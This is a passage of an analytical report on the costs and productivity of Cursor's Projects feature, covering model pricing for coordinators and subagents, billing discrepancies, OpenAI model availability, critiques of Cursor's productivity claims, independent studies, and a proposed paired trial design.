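| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.76 |

For one subagent on Opus 5.5, the sum is:

0.12 × $5 + 3 × $0.20 + 0.04 × $20 = $2.00

Composer's output price is an eighth of Opus's, but switching the subagent from Opus to Composer cuts its bill by only 62%. This is because cached input, which makes up most of the Composer bill, costs the same with both models. Comparing output prices alone therefore overstates the saving.

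The coordinator runs for longer. If it takes 150 steps, its conversation grows to 160,000 tokens and it writes 60,000 of them, it costs $4.40 on Opus 5.5. The whole job then costs:

| Coordinator | Subagents | Individual plan | Teams plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | $93 | $112 |
| Opus 5.5 | Composer 2.5 Fast | $54 | $57 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | $44 | $63 |
| Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | $24 | $43 |
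| Opus 5.5 | Composer 2.5 | $20 | $23 |
| Composer 2.5 | Composer 2.5 | $18 | $18 |

The Composer part costs nothing extra until the weekly usage runs out. A strong coordinator adds less than $2 on an individual plan, so there is little reason to choose a cheaper one.

Cursor's charge of $0.25 per million tokens raises the cost of the all-Opus job by more than 40%. The charge applies to cached tokens too, and for Opus it is higher than the price of the cached tokens themselves. Models whose cached input is priced below $0.10 are exempt. Sonnet 5.5 is not exempt, because its price is exactly $0.10.

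Lyu and colleagues found that cheaper workers don't always save money. In this example, a Composer subagent could use about 2.6 times as many tokens as an Opus one before costing more.

The engineer's time matters more than the price of the model. Moving the 20 subagents from Opus to Composer saves about $25 on an individual plan, or $1.24 per subagent. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and each subagent produces one pull request, 45 extra seconds of review per pull request would cancel the saving. I expect weaker code to add more review time than that. Cheaper models are therefore better suited to jobs where mistakes are easy to see, such as restyling a page, than to changing how the shop calculates tax.

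Subscriptions can also become expensive without doing much. Providers often clear their caches within minutes, so each time an hourly coordinator wakes, processing its whole conversation may cost the full price. At 80,000 tokens on Opus 5.5, that is $0.40 each time, or $288 over a 30-day month, even if nothing has happened. The same timer would cost about $29 on Composer. A timer that runs only on weekday mornings is cheaper still.

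### Subagents on the wrong model

The estimate above assumes that each subagent runs on the model the user chose, but in October and November, users on Cursor's forum reported otherwise. One said that a subagent set to Composer 2.5 ran on the Fast version instead. Others said that Bugbot did the same, and that a subagent switched to Grok 4.7 Fast after waiting for a background command. If all 20 subagents in the example ran on Composer 2.5 Fast, they would cost $49 instead of $15, which is more than they would cost on Opus.

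The complaint is older than those threads. In *Now with subagent to make a plan is make my credits burn*, from when Composer 2 was current, one user on an old per-request plan paid 28 cents for a single prompt. The prompt itself cost 4 cents, and the three subagents the agent started cost 8 cents each. Users in the thread asked to choose the subagents' model, turn off the Fast version, or turn off subagents altogether.

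Cursor replied that its built-in subagents used a faster and cheaper model by default, and that the main agent, Opus 4.6 in the first user's case, also used many tokens. It suggested planning with a lighter main model. It said it was tracking requests for more control but had no date for a change. Later threads suggest that users now have a choice they previously lacked, but that the software sometimes fails to apply it.

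It is hard to check which model a subagent used. In *Subagents billing issue*, Zhuocun reports telling a cloud agent to use Composer for its subagents, but the dashboard listed a million tokens under Sonnet 4.6, the main agent's model. Cursor replied that the dashboard shows one line per turn and doesn't separate the subagents, but that it bills every call at the right rate. The user can't confirm this from the dashboard.

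A team can get a rough estimate of the cost by running a small job with one subagent before starting 20, and comparing the prepaid balance and weekly usage before and after. If a job meant to run only on Composer uses three times as much as expected, Composer's Fast version is a likely reason.

### OpenAI's models stay after all

OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models from Cursor but reached a new agreement on 2 December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2, will be available in Grok Build. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

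OpenAI announced the withdrawal on 28 August in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also withheld new models until the November cutoff. Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). So most customers would have noticed little, but a team that had built its approval agent around GPT would have had eleven weeks to replace it.

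Such a team couldn't simply have used its own OpenAI account. OpenAI said at the time that a customer's own key works only in Cursor's local chat and agent features. The parts that matter most for a Project, which are Cloud Agents, Automations and the SDK, can use only models that Cursor supplies.

With the agreement in place, a team can again choose OpenAI's models on price and quality. For work lasting several months, it should still choose a second model from another company and test it early on a few tasks. In a migration, the team could give the second model two of the ten pilot pull requests. It would then know whether its written method works with both models, and switching later would be much less disruptive.

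### Cursor's productivity figures

The launch post for Projects calls the product "a substantial productivity multiplier". Robbins and Lindh report that new users merge 30% more pull requests and that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many.

Cursor doesn't say how many people these figures cover, over what period, or whom they were compared with. "30% more" could mean more than the same people merged before, or more than colleagues who don't use Projects. The figures appeared on the day Projects launched and follow a description of how Cursor's own staff use it, so the users were probably Cursor's engineers, perhaps with some early testers. Those engineers can ask the tool's developers for help.

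The sixfold figure is especially vulnerable to selection, because people who mainly use Projects chose to do so. Suppose an average engineer merges 10 pull requests a month and a heavy user of Projects merges 60. That is six times as many, but the gain depends on how many the heavy user merged before:

| Heavy user's earlier rate | Rate with Projects | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 500% |
| 20 | 60 | 200% |
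| 40 | 60 | 50% |
| 60 | 60 | None |

All four rows fit Cursor's claim. The third seems more realistic than the first, since an engineer who already runs many agents is likely to try a tool for running more of them. Even the 50% may be too high. If better models raised everyone's output by 20% over the same months, the engineer would have reached 48 without Projects, and the gain from Projects would be 25%.

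Timing can also make Projects look more effective than they are. People tend to start a Project when they face a large job with many small parts, so they would have merged more pull requests that month anyway. This also affects the 30% figure, even if Cursor compared each new user with their own past.

Counting pull requests causes a different problem, because the count depends on how the work is split. The shop could restyle 300 pages in 30 pull requests of ten pages each or in 300 of one page each. The second way is safer and easier to review, but it produces ten times the count for the same work. Agents make small pull requests easy to produce, so a team that uses agents well will split its work into smaller pieces.

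Projects also do upkeep that nobody did before. For example, an engineer who used to merge 10 feature changes a month might now merge 12, plus 48 tiny fixes to buttons and menus. That is six times as many merged changes, but only 20% more feature changes. The tiny fixes have some value, though customers would hardly consider the engineer six times as productive.

The sixfold figure is close to useless for planning, but an increase of around 30% is believable because outside research has found a similar gain for an earlier Cursor product.

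### What independent studies measured

*AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar, University of Chicago, 2025) compares companies that were already using Cursor with companies that weren't, before and after Cursor made its agent the default way to write code. After the change, the companies already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests than the comparison would predict. Neither the share of changes later reverted nor the average size of a pull request changed noticeably, so the increase probably didn't come from splitting work into smaller pull requests. The study relied on Cursor's data, and the companies in it had chosen to buy Cursor, but it is still much better evidence than the launch post.

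*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results. It matched 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, identified mainly by its settings files, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the increase had mostly disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and these increases lasted. The study also found signs that the extra complexity slowed the projects down later.

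A randomised trial deals with selection best, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran one. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

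METR began a second trial in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may not have saved any time. However, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the true gain was larger than estimated. METR considered the data too weak to settle the size of the effect and began redesigning the experiment.

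*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, early 2026) bears on whether Cursor's Projects would add much for people who already use agents. It compares open-source projects that had used AI code editors before they tried coding agents with projects that hadn't. The large gains in speed came in projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool. Those that had already used an AI editor gained little, or gained only briefly, while warnings and complexity went up in both groups. Cursor's customers resemble the projects that already had an editor. The study covers ordinary agents, so it doesn't show whether a coordinator would change the result.

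These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. METR timed individual tasks, while Sarkar counted what whole companies merged. Someone could take 19% longer on each task and still finish more in a week by running two at once. If the two tasks overlapped perfectly, that person would finish about 68% more (2 ÷ 1.19). Lines of code, which He and colleagues counted, can rise because agents do more or because they use more lines to do the same thing.

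The people also differed. METR's first group knew their projects extremely well and had little to gain from an agent that had to be told what they already knew. A new employee in an unfamiliar codebase might gain much more. Open-source volunteers can also lose interest after a burst of activity, and companies usually don't let employees do that.

METR's first result is the most affected by its age. The study used models from early 2025, so a team choosing between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 shouldn't expect to be 19% slower. The data in the other studies also predates those models and the launch of Projects. I'd rely more on two findings that don't depend so directly on a model's ability. Developers misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, so asking a team whether Projects helped won't show whether it did. The drop in code quality appeared later than the gain in speed, so a trial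 that ends after two weeks will probably look too favourable.

### A trial a team can run

The shop could learn more from its own migration than from any of these studies, because restyling pages involves many similar tasks, which a fair comparison requires.

A Project should be compared with ordinary Cloud Agents, not with work done by hand. Engineers are more likely to accept either option, which avoids the problem that METR ran into. The shop has probably already decided to use agents, so it needs to know whether a coordinator, shared context and subscriptions add enough to justify their cost.

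The engineer in charge picks 60 pages and sorts them into 30 pairs, matching pages of similar difficulty. A coin toss decides which page in each pair goes to the Project, and the other goes to a Cloud Agent that someone starts by hand with the same written method. Both groups use the same model. The engineer has to settle the pairs before tossing the coin, or easy pages may end up in the group they hope will win. If the Project fails on a page and a person finishes it, the page still counts as the Project's.

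The shop records the following for every page:

- the engineer's minutes from writing the request to merging the change, including review, corrections and time spent restarting stuck agents
- the number of days until the page is live
- any revert, later repair or incident within 90 days
- the spending on models, from the balance before and after each batch
- the change in the amount of code and in static analysis warnings.

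The number of pull requests isn't on the list. Every page is one unit of work, however many pull requests it takes.

The shop should give half the reviews to someone who doesn't know which group a page belongs to, though branch names may sometimes reveal the group. A reviewer who likes Projects may read its pages more generously and finish sooner. The shop should also keep the Project's notes away from the other agents during the trial, since those notes are part of what it is testing.

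Thirty pairs are enough to detect only a large difference. If the times within a pair typically differ by a factor of about 1.8 for reasons unrelated to the tool, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 27% in the engineer's time. Detecting a 14% reduction would take about 120 pairs. Reverts and incidents will be too rare to compare, since at a rate of 2% each group would average fewer than one. They are still worth recording, because three reverts among 30 pages would be a reason to stop, regardless of any time saved.

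The last step is to convert the results to money. Suppose a page takes 50 minutes of the engineer's time with a Cloud Agent and 35 with the Project. At $100 an hour, the Project saves $25 per page. If models cost $2 more per page with the Project, the net saving is $23. Setting up the Project took four hours, or $400, so it breaks even at the 18th page. Over all 300 pages, it would save about $6,500. It would lose money on a feature that needs five pull requests.
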